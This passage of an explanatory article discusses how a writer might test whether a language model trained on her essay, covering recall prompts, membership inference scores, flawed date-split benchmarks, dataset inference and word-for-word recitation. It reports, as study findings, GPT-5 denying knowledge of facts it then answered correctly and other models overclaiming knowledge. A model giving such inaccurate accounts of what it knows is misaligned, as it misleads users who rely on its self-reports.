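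The first token reveals part of the answer. "Pet" narrows the surname in the clock essay to Pettifer, Peterson and a few others. To check whether the models were using only this information, Sok and colleagues compared correct beginnings with incorrect ones of the same type that the model had rated equally probable. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they had stored at least some of the answers.

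### Why thinking helps

Recalling Pettifer's name requires no working out, so it is not obvious why thinking should help a model do it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons. One is the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking.

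The other reason is that models tend to write down related facts as they think, and these facts help them recall the answer. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking. But when the model had made up some of the facts, its answer was more likely to be wrong. For example, a model that wrongly recalls that an essay is about a Swiss clock may go on to invent a Swiss clockmaker.

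Reasoning models may not recall what they learned as well as they could by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. The models don't need this instruction for mathematics, but the study concludes from the comparison that their default reasoning is not their best for recalling facts.

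### Refusals, caution and filters

After pretraining, developers also change how a model answers. Suppose the model gives the name Pettifer a 20% probability and spreads the rest over dozens of other surnames. If reviewers have consistently preferred "I don't know" to a confident error, the model may learn to decline in such cases. The blogger then gets the same reply she would get from a model that had never trained on her essay.

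Kassis's experiment shows that whether a model answers or declines depends on its instructions. With no special instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 never attributed a wrong position to an expert on the 20 obscure questions, and declined instead. With a one-line instruction to take on the expert's persona, it gave a position other than the documented one in one to three answers, depending on the grader. Asking a model to answer as the blogger might therefore produce more answers, but some would be invented.

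Training to protect people's privacy can also keep a model from answering. Berglund and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, and that this might have kept it from answering some questions about celebrities' families. They repeated the test on Meta's first LLaMA models, which had no such training, and these too were much better at naming a celebrity's parent than at naming the celebrity when given the parent. A model is more likely to have learned not to discuss an ordinary blogger than a film star, so a question about Pettifer and the clock is less likely to be refused than one about the blogger's own life.

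Rules like those in Claude Fable 5.1's system prompt can also stop a model from reproducing text, as can a filter, which is a separate program that compares the model's output with protected text and blocks or cuts off a match. Using the API avoids the app's system prompt, but a filter on the developer's servers could still apply.

The blogger should count refusals and cut-off replies separately from wrong answers. If the model refuses 40 of 50 requests to continue her essay and gets the other ten wrong, only those ten count as failed attempts.

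### Can the model say what it was trained on?

A model can't look up whether "The Clock on the Landing" was in its training data, just as it can't look up its own cutoff date. Asking it directly would be much simpler, but its "yes" or "no" may only reflect how plausible the title sounds.

Asking a model whether it knows a particular fact is more reasonable, since its own uncertainty could be a guide. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tested models' claims to know facts with FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about US stock prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions. For each fact, a model first chose the correct value from three or four options. In a separate question, it chose a value together with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value" and a best guess. The researchers measured knowledge on 1,340 of these facts, leaving out prices and statistics that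 a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. They kept all 333 interest-rate decisions, but scored them so that always answering "unchanged", which is correct in 78% of months, would earn only a third of the marks. Guessing would score about 27% overall.

GPT-5 answered 76% of these controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts in the full set. It was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know a value and 61% of the time when it denied knowing it. For instance, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then picked the correct figure, $55.51.

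The 61% figure understates the problem because it includes facts from after GPT-5's knowledge cutoff, where its denials were justified and its accuracy was only 33%. Among the earlier facts it denied knowing, its accuracy was 75%.

Some of those answers may have been good estimates, since a model that remembers the December and February prices can make a sensible choice for January. The controls don't rule this out. The questions were also multiple choice, so GPT-5 might not have been able to produce $55.51 without seeing the options. Still, its denials were a poor guide to what it had retained.

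Other models made the opposite mistake. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, claimed to know 71% of the facts but answered only 36% of the controlled questions correctly. The wording of the question also affected how often a model claimed to know something. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before each event, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed.

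The blogger should therefore ask for a best guess, and grade it, even if the model says it doesn't know her essay. A claim to know the essay isn't evidence either, unless the model can supply details.

### Wording the questions

A model is most likely to answer correctly when the question resembles the text it trained on. For the clock essay, the blogger could paste everything before the sentence about Pettifer, exactly as she published it, and then ask, "Who opens the clock's case in the next sentence?" Calderon and colleagues used this format to test encoding. Because the answer is one name instead of a passage, the question is also less likely to trigger a refusal to reproduce text.

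She can then ask for Pettifer's name from the title alone, and for the title from Pettifer's name. If the model succeeds only with the lead-in, it may have stored the text but be unable to recall it easily. If it fails in every form, she can try a multiple-choice question with Pettifer and three equally plausible surnames, such as Pargeter, Pelling and Prewett, changing the order each time.

She should run each question with thinking on and with it off, if the model allows this. Thinking improves both recall and guessing. In Calderon and colleagues' results, it produced correct answers for up to a fifth of the facts that models had apparently not encoded. A long lead-in can also make guessing easier. Her unpublished control essays therefore need a lead-in of the same length, the same choice of formats and the same thinking setting.

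## Can a model's word probabilities reveal training that questions miss?

Training on the clock essay may have made its wording slightly more probable, even if the model fails every question about it. A tester can look for that change by giving the model the essay and recording the probability of each word. Most methods of membership inference work this way, and they can detect traces far too faint for a recall test. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) selected the 1,000 texts that their test rated most likely to be in a model's training data. The model had trained on 713 of them, whereas random selection would have given about 500. Yet a continuation test would have failed on all 713, because even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

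The same result shows that the test is weak evidence about any single text. The model had not been trained on the other 287 texts, although the test had rated them among the most likely of several million to be training data.

### Scoring a text by its word probabilities

The simplest score is the average loss, which is the mean of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave each one. This is also the logarithm of perplexity. The tester flags a text as likely training data if its loss falls below some threshold. But a plainly written text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, because most of its words are already easy to predict and training hardly changes their probabilities.

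*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) therefore proposed Min-K%, which looks only at the tokens that the model predicted worst:

Min-K%(x) = average of log p over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities

A refinement, Min-K%++, also takes account of how predictable each point in the text was. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives its score for one token as

z(t) = [ log p(t | preceding tokens) − μ ] / σ

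Here μ is the average log probability of a next token sampled from the model's own predictions, and σ is the standard deviation of that log probability. Min-K%++ then averages the lowest k% of these scores. For both versions, a higher result suggests that the model was trained on the text.

Suppose a model gives the following probabilities to five words of the clock essay, and each word is one token. The numbers are invented.

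| Word | Probability | log p | μ | σ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 0.10 | −2.30 | −4.0 | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| Pettifer | 0.001 | −6.91 | −5.5 | 2.5 | −0.56 |
| opened | 0.05 | −3.00 | −3.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| the | 0.60 | −0.51 | −1.2 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| case | 0.25 | −1.39 | −2.2 | 1.6 | 0.51 |

The average loss is 2.82. With k at 40, Min-K% uses the two least probable words, "Pettifer" and "opened", and comes to −4.95. Min-K%++ uses the two lowest values of z, which belong to the same words, and comes to −0.16. "Pettifer" looks much less odd by this measure because almost any name could have followed "When", and the model had spread its probability across many words.

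If training on the essay raises the probability of "Pettifer" to 0.01 and changes nothing else, the average loss falls by 0.46 and Min-K% rises by 1.15. Min-K% changes more because it averages the change over two words instead of five. The larger change does not by itself make Min-K% a better test, because rare words also vary more from one text to the next, which adds noise.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes two other scores that correct for texts that are easy to predict. One subtracts the text's loss under a second model, and the other divides the loss by the text's compressed file size. The paper also reports that changing a small fraction of the words in a training text can make these tests classify it as unused, so the blogger would have to test the exact wording she published.

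### Comparing the model with others

None of these scores shows what the essay's loss would have been if the developer had left the essay out. The likelihood-ratio attack estimates this by training other models:

1. Collect a large pool of texts that includes the essay, and train many models, each on a random half of the pool. About half of them will have trained on the essay.
2. Measure the essay's loss in every model.
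3. Fit one bell curve to the losses from the models trained with the essay and another to the losses from those trained without it.
4. Measure the essay's loss in the suspect model and compute

ratio = (height of the "with" curve at that loss) / (height of the "without" curve at that loss)

A ratio above one favours training, and the tester can require a higher ratio to reduce false positives. Suppose the essay's loss averages 2.83 in models trained on it and 2.90 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. If its loss in the suspect model is 2.80, the ratio is about 1.6. That is weak evidence, even though 2.80 is below the average for models trained on the essay. Two distributions this close give an AUC of 0.69.

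*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) based the attack on the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Under this lemma, if the tester knows both distributions exactly, no test has a higher true positive rate than the likelihood ratio test at the same false positive rate. The attack only approximates this ideal because it reduces each model to a single loss and assumes that both distributions are bell curves.

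### What access each test needs

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Average loss, Min-K% | The probability of every token in the essay |
| Min-K%++ | The probability of every possible token at every point in the essay |
| Likelihood-ratio attack | The essay's loss, and dozens or hundreds of similar models trained with and without it |
| Recall tests | Only the model's answers |

The blogger can compute the first three scores for a model that she can download. Commercial interfaces usually return only text. Some have also returned probabilities for a few likely tokens at each point in the model's own answer, but these don't score a text that the user supplies. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that closed models such as GPT-3 do not provide the full set of probabilities that Min-K%++ requires. A short list of likely tokens would also be of little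 use for Min-K%, which depends on unlikely words such as "Pettifer".

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a neutral party, such as a law enforcement agency, could obtain the loss from the developer and run the test for an author. The paper acknowledges that this would need a legal framework, because a developer could otherwise refuse.

### How early tests came to look accurate

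The paper that introduced Min-K% also introduced WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia articles about events. It treated articles from before 2017 as used in training and articles from 2023 onwards as unused. Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA with a LLaMA model, and Min-K%++ later reached 0.84. But old and new articles also differ in ways that can be detected without a language model. For example, an article that mentions an election in 2023 can't be from 2016.

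Duan and colleagues were the first to point out the problem. They tested the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile except for some texts its makers had set aside at random. The used and unused texts therefore came from the same sources and years, and the tests barely beat guessing. For the largest Pythia model, the AUC across the whole Pile was 0.51 for average loss, 0.52 for Min-K% and 0.56 for the comparison with a second model.

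Detection is difficult partly because texts left out of training are rarely entirely new to the model. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia articles left out of training also appeared in the training data.

Maini and colleagues showed directly that Min-K% was detecting differences in date. They kept WikiMIA's recent articles but replaced the old ones with Wikipedia texts that the Pile's makers had held back, so the models had trained on neither group. Min-K% still separated the groups with an AUC of about 0.7, scoring the older texts as if they had been in the training data.

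Two other groups built classifiers that did not use a language model. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) used a program that only counts the words in each text. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried similar programs on eight published test sets and beat the best reported attack on every one. On WikiMIA, they first labeled a text "used" if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later. At a false positive rate of 5%, this rule identified 52.3% of the used texts, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Counting words raised the figure to 94.7%.

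The scores below are AUCs. The last column is from Meeus and colleagues.

| Used and unused texts | Best reported test of a model | Word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new Wikipedia events (WikiMIA) | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Old and new books (BookMIA) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Older and newer academic papers | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia articles split at random | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The third row is Meeus's own earlier test for academic papers, which now looks no better than counting words. In his earlier test on books, he had tried to prevent this problem by choosing used and unused books from the same period, all first published between 1850 and 1910. The two groups still differed because Project Gutenberg, which puts old books online, had changed its standard notices over the years. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, word counts still separated the groups with an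 AUC of 0.89. The remaining clues included old spellings and offensive words that were less common in the books posted later.

Papers posted only a month apart can differ in wording. Das and colleagues found that papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label from one conference's paper template. GPT-4's release and the conference's deadline were both that March.

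Filtering a random split can bring the problem back. Duan and colleagues made a stricter version of their test set by removing unused texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. The unused texts that remained were unusual, so word counts could distinguish them from the training texts in several sources, with an AUC of 0.78 for medical papers.

By September 2024, researchers had evaluated at least ten new methods on sets split by date. Meeus and colleagues tested five of the newer methods on random splits, and none did significantly better than guessing.

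Researchers still use the flawed sets. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, propose a score that starts with the loss and subtracts half of the model's uncertainty about each token:

score = average of (loss on the token − 0.5 × uncertainty before the token)

The average covers only the first appearance of each token. The idea is reasonable, since a low loss is stronger evidence of training where many continuations were possible. On WikiMIA, the new score averages an AUC of 0.70, against 0.68 for Min-K%. On posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, also split by date, it averages 0.63, but Meeus and colleagues had already reached 0.61 on that set by counting words. Ke and colleagues also tested their method on random splits of the Pile, and those results would be the better guide to how well it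 detects training.

The blogger could make the same mistake with her own essays. If she compares posts from 2019 with unpublished drafts from this year, their scores may differ because her subjects or style changed.

### The strongest test under controlled conditions

The poor results on random splits could have meant that the scores were too crude, or that training on a text once leaves too little trace for any test to detect. To find out which, Hayes and colleagues ran the likelihood-ratio attack on a scale nobody had tried with language models. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random selections from C4, a cleaned-up collection of web text. Each attack used 128 models for comparison, and doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so a shortage of comparison models does not explain the results.

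The attack worked, but not well. When the models saw each text once and the amount of training data suited their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The AUC did not rise steadily with model size. It was highest for a model with 85 million parameters and lowest for one with 489 million.

Training on the same texts twice made them easier to detect overall. A model with 44 million parameters gave an AUC of 0.620 after training once on a full set of texts. When Hayes and colleagues trained the same type of model twice on half the texts, the AUC was 0.744. The smaller set explains little of this difference, since the AUC after the first pass was only 0.628. At very low false positive rates, however, the second pass did not help the attack catch more training texts.

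Long texts and texts used late in training were often easier to detect. The length of the blogger's essay would therefore give her a better chance of detecting training on it than someone who had posted only short comments would have with theirs.

An AUC also doesn't show how much the attack's decision about a single text can change. If two models are trained on the same texts in a different order, the attack can reach different decisions about the same essay. A later version of the study, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Hayes and colleagues, 2025), found that many of the attack's decisions are so unstable that they are statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

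Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker tests could achieve "in this setting". Average loss is a weaker test because it uses only part of the information available to the likelihood-ratio attack. The attack compares each text's loss with the same text's loss in 128 similar models, while the average-loss test applies one threshold to every text. If the attack stays below 0.7 for a given model and training set, average loss should not do better on them.

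The AUC limit of 0.7 does not apply to every model. In the same study, a model with 140 million parameters exceeded it, with an AUC of 0.753, after one pass through about one million texts, roughly a seventh of the amount suited to its size. When Hayes and colleagues trained larger models on the same data, the attack identified more of the training texts, and leading commercial models are far larger than any of theirs. A popular text may also appear many times in the training data, and in the Hubble experiment, repeated copies raised the AUC of much simpler tests well above 0.7. But commercial training sets are also far larger, which reduces each text's influence on the model. An AUC of 0.7 is therefore a reasonable ceiling only for small models trained once on each text, with an amount of data suited to their size. For the clock essay in GPT-6 Astra, the ceiling could be higher or lower.

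### How common used texts are, and what post-training changes

An AUC compares one used text with one unused text, as if the two were equally common. If used texts are rare, even a fairly good test will mostly flag unused ones:

share of flagged texts that are members = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Here π is the share of all tested texts that the developer trained on. The blogger's hypothetical test has 30% power and a 5% false positive rate. If the developer trained on half of the tested texts, 86% of the flagged texts were in the training data, but if the developer trained on 10%, only 40% were.

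In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) examined this effect for the likelihood-ratio attack, using classifiers of images and shopping records, not language models. They assumed that at most 10% of the records were training records, trained the target models with standard methods to avoid overfitting, and set the attack's threshold using only models the attacker had trained. Earlier studies had often set the threshold using the target's own training data, which a real attacker would not have. Under the more realistic conditions, positive results that had almost always been right became much less reliable. When the researchers repeated the training, the records that the attack flagged at the strictest thresholds changed considerably, although the overall ranking of records was more stable.

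How much this matters depends on the text. A blog that has been open to crawlers for ten years may be much more than 10% likely to be in a model's training data. For a draft pasted once into a chatbot, 10% could be too high. The formula also requires a false positive rate, which outsiders can't establish for a particular essay.

Post-training can also make detection harder. In *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied VeilProbe, a test that needs only a model's written output and learns from examples how that output differs between texts used in training and unused texts. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, VeilProbe reached an AUC of 0.936 on excerpts from books. With the version its developer had trained to follow instructions, the AUC fell to 0.888, and the share of used texts caught at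 a 5% false positive rate fell from 68.2% to 53.6%. The instruction-trained version tended to reply like an assistant, which raised the scores of unused texts.

The high starting figure deserves little trust. Das and colleagues expected this set of books to have the same flaws as BookMIA, on which word counts alone reach 0.94. The drop is more informative because both versions of the model were tested on the same texts. Yang and colleagues also developed a correction. They put different cues, such as "Answer" or "Summary", in front of texts known to be unused, measured how the scores shifted, and reduced the influence of those shifts. This raised AUCs by up to 7 percentage points. The method needs texts whose use in training is already known, and a writer testing a commercial model has few that are known to have been used.

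Rewording a text before training on it also weakens these signals, as Ertan and colleagues found in January 2026.

### Adding up weak signals from one author

A writer with many texts can combine them. If each gives a slight hint of training, the hints add up while the random variation partly cancels out. Suppose that all the texts are independent, that their scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the developer used either all of them or none. Then

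AUC for n texts = Φ( √n × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one text) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With an AUC of 0.53 for one text, 100 texts give 0.77, 200 give 0.86 and 500 give 0.95. With 0.51 for one text, even 500 give only 0.71.

Pooling also adds up any other difference between the groups. If the blogger's published essays are on average slightly easier to predict than her drafts, testing 500 of them will make that difference look like strong evidence of training.

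Maini and colleagues call their version of pooling dataset inference. It works as follows:

1. The author supplies published texts that she suspects the developer used, and private texts of the same kind that the developer can't have seen.
2. The tester scores every text with 52 membership tests.
3. On one part of the texts, a simple statistical model learns which scores best separate the published group from the private one.
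4. On the remaining texts, the tester combines the scores using what the model learned, and checks whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

The third step is there because no single test worked on every kind of text. A score that did well on philosophy papers could do worse than guessing on medical abstracts.

The tester repeats the procedure with ten random divisions of the texts and combines the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the developer had not used the texts. The rule for combining them is strict enough that ten p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.65.

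Maini and colleagues tried the method on all 20 sources in the Pile with the largest Pythia model. With 1,000 texts, it gave a p-value below 0.1 for every source. When they compared two groups of texts the model had not been trained on, the p-value never fell below 0.1. For more than half of the sources, about 100 texts were enough. These can be passages from longer works, so one book could supply enough, but a 2,000-word essay could not.

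A writer would have most trouble assembling the private group. In this experiment, the Pile's makers had separated the used and unused texts at random, but a blogger has to find private texts that match her published ones. Maini and colleagues suggest using earlier drafts. However, she presumably published the version she thought was better. If her finished essays are smoother than her drafts, the statistical model in the third step can learn to recognise that difference, and the method could give a positive result for a developer that had never used her work. Withholding a random half of her finished essays from publication would avoid the problem, but few bloggers will have done this.

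*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method and measured its AUC for texts of different lengths. On scientific papers, the AUC was 0.501 for a single sentence, 0.697 for a whole paper and 0.943 for a collection of 500 papers. The same model, a Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, gave much weaker results on text from other sources.

| Source in the Pile | One document | 500 documents |
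|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 0.697 | 0.943 |
| Wikipedia | 0.560 | 0.844 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.513 | 0.709 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 0.519 | 0.615 |
| General web pages | 0.513 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are closest to a personal blog, and in those rows 500 documents gave results little better than guessing. The scientific papers had two advantages: they were long, at about 15,000 tokens each, and a single passage from them gave a slightly better signal. Puerto and colleagues found that pooling helps only if the AUC for one passage is above about 0.51. The results also varied widely. The 0.709 for Hacker News is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.34.

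These scores seem to conflict with the results of Maini and colleagues, who succeeded on every source, including general web pages. This may be because Maini and colleagues used a model almost twice as large, 1,000 texts instead of 500 documents, and 52 scores instead of ten. They also fitted the combination of scores to the same collection they were testing. A blogger with 500 posts might not do as well as their results suggest, especially against a commercial model with a much larger training set.

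Pooling needs far fewer texts if the developer used them in a later, smaller stage of training. Puerto and colleagues trained a smaller Pythia model further on four passes through a set of Wikipedia articles, and collections of 100 articles were enough for an AUC above 0.9. In another model, fine-tuned to answer questions with written-out reasoning, testing a single question gave an AUC of 0.793 and testing a collection of 20 gave 0.993. When only half of the questions in a collection had been used in fine-tuning, the test classified the collection as used about half of the time. The test could therefore miss training on a writer's posts if a filter had removed some of them.

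A tester can also try to find out whether the developer used anything by a particular person. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) tested this on fine-tuned models. The tester needs only a few samples of the person's writing, which don't have to be the texts that the developer used. In some cases the attack was almost perfect. It worked best on people who wrote unlike everyone else, whose texts shared recognisable features, or who had contributed a large part of the fine-tuning data. A blogger who always signs off with the same odd phrase might be easier to detect, but her chats would be a tiny part of the conversations that a large company could use for fine-tuning.

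## Does a correct answer prove that the model was trained on the document?

Suppose the blogger runs her test through the API and supplies only the essay's title. The model correctly answers that the clock lost four minutes a week and that a man named Pettifer offered to cure it. The developer may have trained on "The Clock on the Landing", but a model could also have given this answer without her essay in its training data.

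### Other routes to the right answer

The model may have guessed. "Pettifer" would be hard to guess, unless he is a local clockmaker who appears in a dozen of her other posts. A model trained on those posts but not on this one might name him because he is the person most likely to have opened a clock in her writing. Her unpublished control essays would reveal this kind of informed guess only if he appears in them too.

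A model could also learn the answer from other people's writing about the essay. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their book as evidence. A model could write such a summary after training on the book's Wikipedia page but not the book. For the clock essay, a forum thread in which readers argue about Pettifer's offer would be enough.

A later text can also carry the essay's content without mentioning it. Another writer might read the blogger's essay and publish his own piece on why old clocks should keep their faults. If the developer collected only his piece, the model's answer would derive partly from her essay even though the essay was never in the training data. Someone who had never read her work might also reach the same conclusion.

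How plausible these explanations are depends on what the model got right.

| What the model gets right | Guess or independent discovery | Quotation, review or later text |
|---|---|---|
| The essay's argument | Easily | Easily |
| "Four minutes a week" | Rarely | Yes, if the writer repeated the number |
| Pettifer's name | Very rarely, unless he is in her other posts | Yes, if the writer named him |
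| A long passage, word for word | Almost never | Only from a copy or a long quotation |

A correct answer is evidence of training to the extent that the essay made it more likely:

strength of evidence = Pr[ correct answer, given training with the essay ] / Pr[ correct answer, given training without it ]

Suppose a model trained with the essay would name Pettifer 30% of the time, and a model trained without it would name him 25% of the time because of the forum thread. The ratio of these figures is 1.2, so if the blogger had thought it 50% likely that the developer used her essay, she should now think it about 55% likely. If nobody else had ever written about Pettifer, the second figure might be 0.1%. The ratio would then be 300, and she could be more than 99% sure. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often a model trained without the essay would name Pettifer, which she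 can't measure.

### The model that nobody has trained

That number is the test's false positive rate for this essay, and Zhang and colleagues base their argument on it. They use the term "training data proof" for evidence that would convince a third party, such as a judge, that a model was trained on a text. The accuser has to show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the developer had left the text out. No outsider can retrain a commercial model without the text, so researchers have looked for other texts they could use to estimate how such a model would behave.

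The most common choice for comparison is texts written after the model's training ended, since the developer can't have used them. But later texts differ from earlier ones in ways that have nothing to do with training, as the test sets split by date showed. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a perfect method of scoring texts wouldn't solve the problem, because the accuser would still have no sample of how the model responds to the disputed text when it hasn't trained on it.

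Meeus and colleagues tried to reduce the difference by choosing texts from just before and just after a model's cutoff. For OpenLLaMA, an open model with a February 2023 cutoff, they compared academic papers from the month before and the month after. The two groups were much more alike, although Das and colleagues still found telltale words in papers posted only a month apart.

Zhang and colleagues raise several other objections to this approach. It only works for texts from around the cutoff, so it couldn't support an accusation about an essay from 2019. The reported cutoff may also be wrong, in which case some of the supposedly unused texts could be in the training data. And a developer may have collected a source long before the cutoff. If the company scraped a newspaper's site in 2022 and the cutoff was April 2023, a test of the newspaper's articles from March 2023 would find nothing,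 even though thousands of its older articles were in the data. Texts from just before the cutoff are also the hardest to detect, because other sites have had little time to copy them.

Maini and colleagues suggested using unpublished drafts for dataset inference. Drafts avoid the problem of dates but may be less polished than the finished essay. Zhang and colleagues consider it a more serious problem that publishing a text changes what other people write.

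### Harry Potter and Leo Osborne

In their fictitious history of the Harry Potter books, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, and "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone" was just as likely to be the title. According to British name statistics, Leo and Osborne are about as common as Harry and Potter. The unpublished version differs from the published one only in the name, so it can't be less polished.

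Suppose a developer collects a large amount of web text and deletes every excerpt from the Harry Potter books before training. In a stronger version of this case, Zhang and colleagues have the developer keep only freely licensed text, such as Wikipedia. A tester then measures how well the model predicts the first book as published and how well it predicts the same text with "Leo Osborne" in place of "Harry Potter".

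A model that was never trained on the Harry Potter books will almost certainly still do better on the published version than on one that renames the boy wizard Leo Osborne. Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter and none about Leo Osborne the wizard. The tester would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained on the books.

For a fair comparison, someone would have to replace Harry Potter with Leo Osborne in every review, news story and piece of fan fiction, and even undo the books' effect on how many parents named their sons Harry. They would then have to retrain the model on this altered web.

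The objection is much weaker for an essay that hardly anyone read. If nobody linked to the clock essay or discussed Pettifer, publishing it changed almost nothing else in the training data, so the blogger's drafts are better controls than Rowling's would be. But a model is also least likely to memorize an essay like this. A writer can avoid the problem by planting a random string that no reader will notice and ranking it against other strings they could equally well have planted.

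### How much the objection rules out

Zhang and colleagues do not claim that membership tests are useless. Researchers who train the models themselves, as Hayes and colleagues did, can leave out texts at random and count how often the test wrongly flags them. Such results show how well a strong test can work, but they do not give the false positive rate for testing whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on a particular essay.

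One could also object that the standard is too high. Civil courts in the United States usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and a model's answer can support a claim without proving it. If server logs showed that a developer's crawler had downloaded the clock essay, the model's ability to name Pettifer would strengthen the case. A blogger who is only deciding whether to block crawlers needs even less certainty.

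This objection is partly right. The argument shows that nobody can promise a known error rate, such as "there is a 1% chance that this accusation is wrong", but some estimates can still be better than others. If a search finds no mention of Pettifer outside the essay, and models released before the essay never produce his name, a lucky guess is hard to believe. These checks can still miss a private forum or a deleted review, so the blogger can't give a judge a reliable error rate.

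### When the model recites a long passage

Zhang and colleagues accept that a model's output can prove it was trained on a document when the output reproduces a long passage word for word. The passage should be hard to predict and run to, for example, 50 tokens or two to three sentences, and the prompt must not contain the answer.

A model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" has shown nothing, because there is hardly any other way to continue. Nor has a model that repeats a random code after the user types the code and asks for it back. Zhang and colleagues contrast these cases with the opening of a *New York Times* article about a Russian plan to pay militants for killing coalition troops. The sentence could have continued in countless ways, but ChatGPT had memorised the newspaper's wording. They estimate the chance of a false alarm as roughly

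false positive rate ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible outputs)

This formula treats every plausible output as equally likely, which they admit is a simplification. Perplexity gives a more realistic estimate, because it already reflects how predictable the words are. If a model has a given perplexity on a passage of n tokens, its chance of writing exactly that passage in one attempt at temperature one is

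chance = 1 / perplexityⁿ

The perplexity here has to be that of a model trained without the passage.

| Perplexity | Chance for 7 tokens | Chance for 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (for example, a standard legal notice) | 28% | 1 in 9,100 |
| 2 | 1 in 128 | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |

How strongly a word-for-word match suggests training depends on how predictable the passage is, as well as how long it is. In 1,000 attempts, a model would have about a 10% chance of producing by luck a 50-token legal notice with a perplexity of about 1.2, but only about a one-in-a-trillion chance for a passage of the same length with a perplexity of 2.

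Here too, nobody knows the perplexity of a commercial model trained without the essay, but the estimate can be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If the blogger estimates a perplexity of 10 from an older model and the true figure is 3, the chance of a lucky match on 50 tokens is still below one in 10²³. A single name or a summary of an argument leaves no such margin for error. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier studies that followed these rules reported no false positives.

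Cooper and colleagues extracted a nearly exact copy of the first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B. Luck can't explain a match that long. A model could learn a famous paragraph from quotations in other documents, but it could hardly learn an entire novel in the right order that way. But many books that a developer used for training, such as *Sandman Slim*, leave no such evidence.

### Passages that survive deletion

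The removal experiment by Liu and colleagues seems to contradict this, since a model trained without any exact copy of the texts still produced up to 40% of the completions. If that were the false positive rate for recitation, even a long match would be weak evidence that the model was trained on the document.

The details make the result less alarming. The model received the first 25 tokens of each 50-token sequence and had to write only the other 25, half the length that Zhang and colleagues suggest. The researchers searched the original data for text similar to a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near copies of every one. The model had not composed the passage afresh in any case they examined. The strictest filter removed any stretch of data that shared five consecutive tokens with a target. Simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, were more common among the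 roughly 1% of completions that survived it.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the removal experiment on a small open model, OLMo-2-1B. Many of the texts that the model could complete before the removal were software licences and other boilerplate. Such texts exist in thousands of slightly different versions, so the model can still learn them from near-copies after the exact copies are deleted. A paragraph about Pettifer and the clock is unlikely to exist in so many versions.

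Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately train a model to recite a text without using an intact copy. They chose three texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each text, either by replacing many of the tokens with random ones or by randomly switching letters between upper and lower case, which changes how a model divides the words into tokens. They then fine-tuned existing models on the damaged versions.

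Several models could then complete the original. Even the smallest, with half a billion parameters, completed it word for word after training on versions with about half of the tokens replaced. Larger models generally did better. A dishonest developer could therefore train a model to recite a text and truthfully state that no long passage from it was in the data. But making the damaged versions requires the original, so the recitation would still be evidence that someone had used the text.

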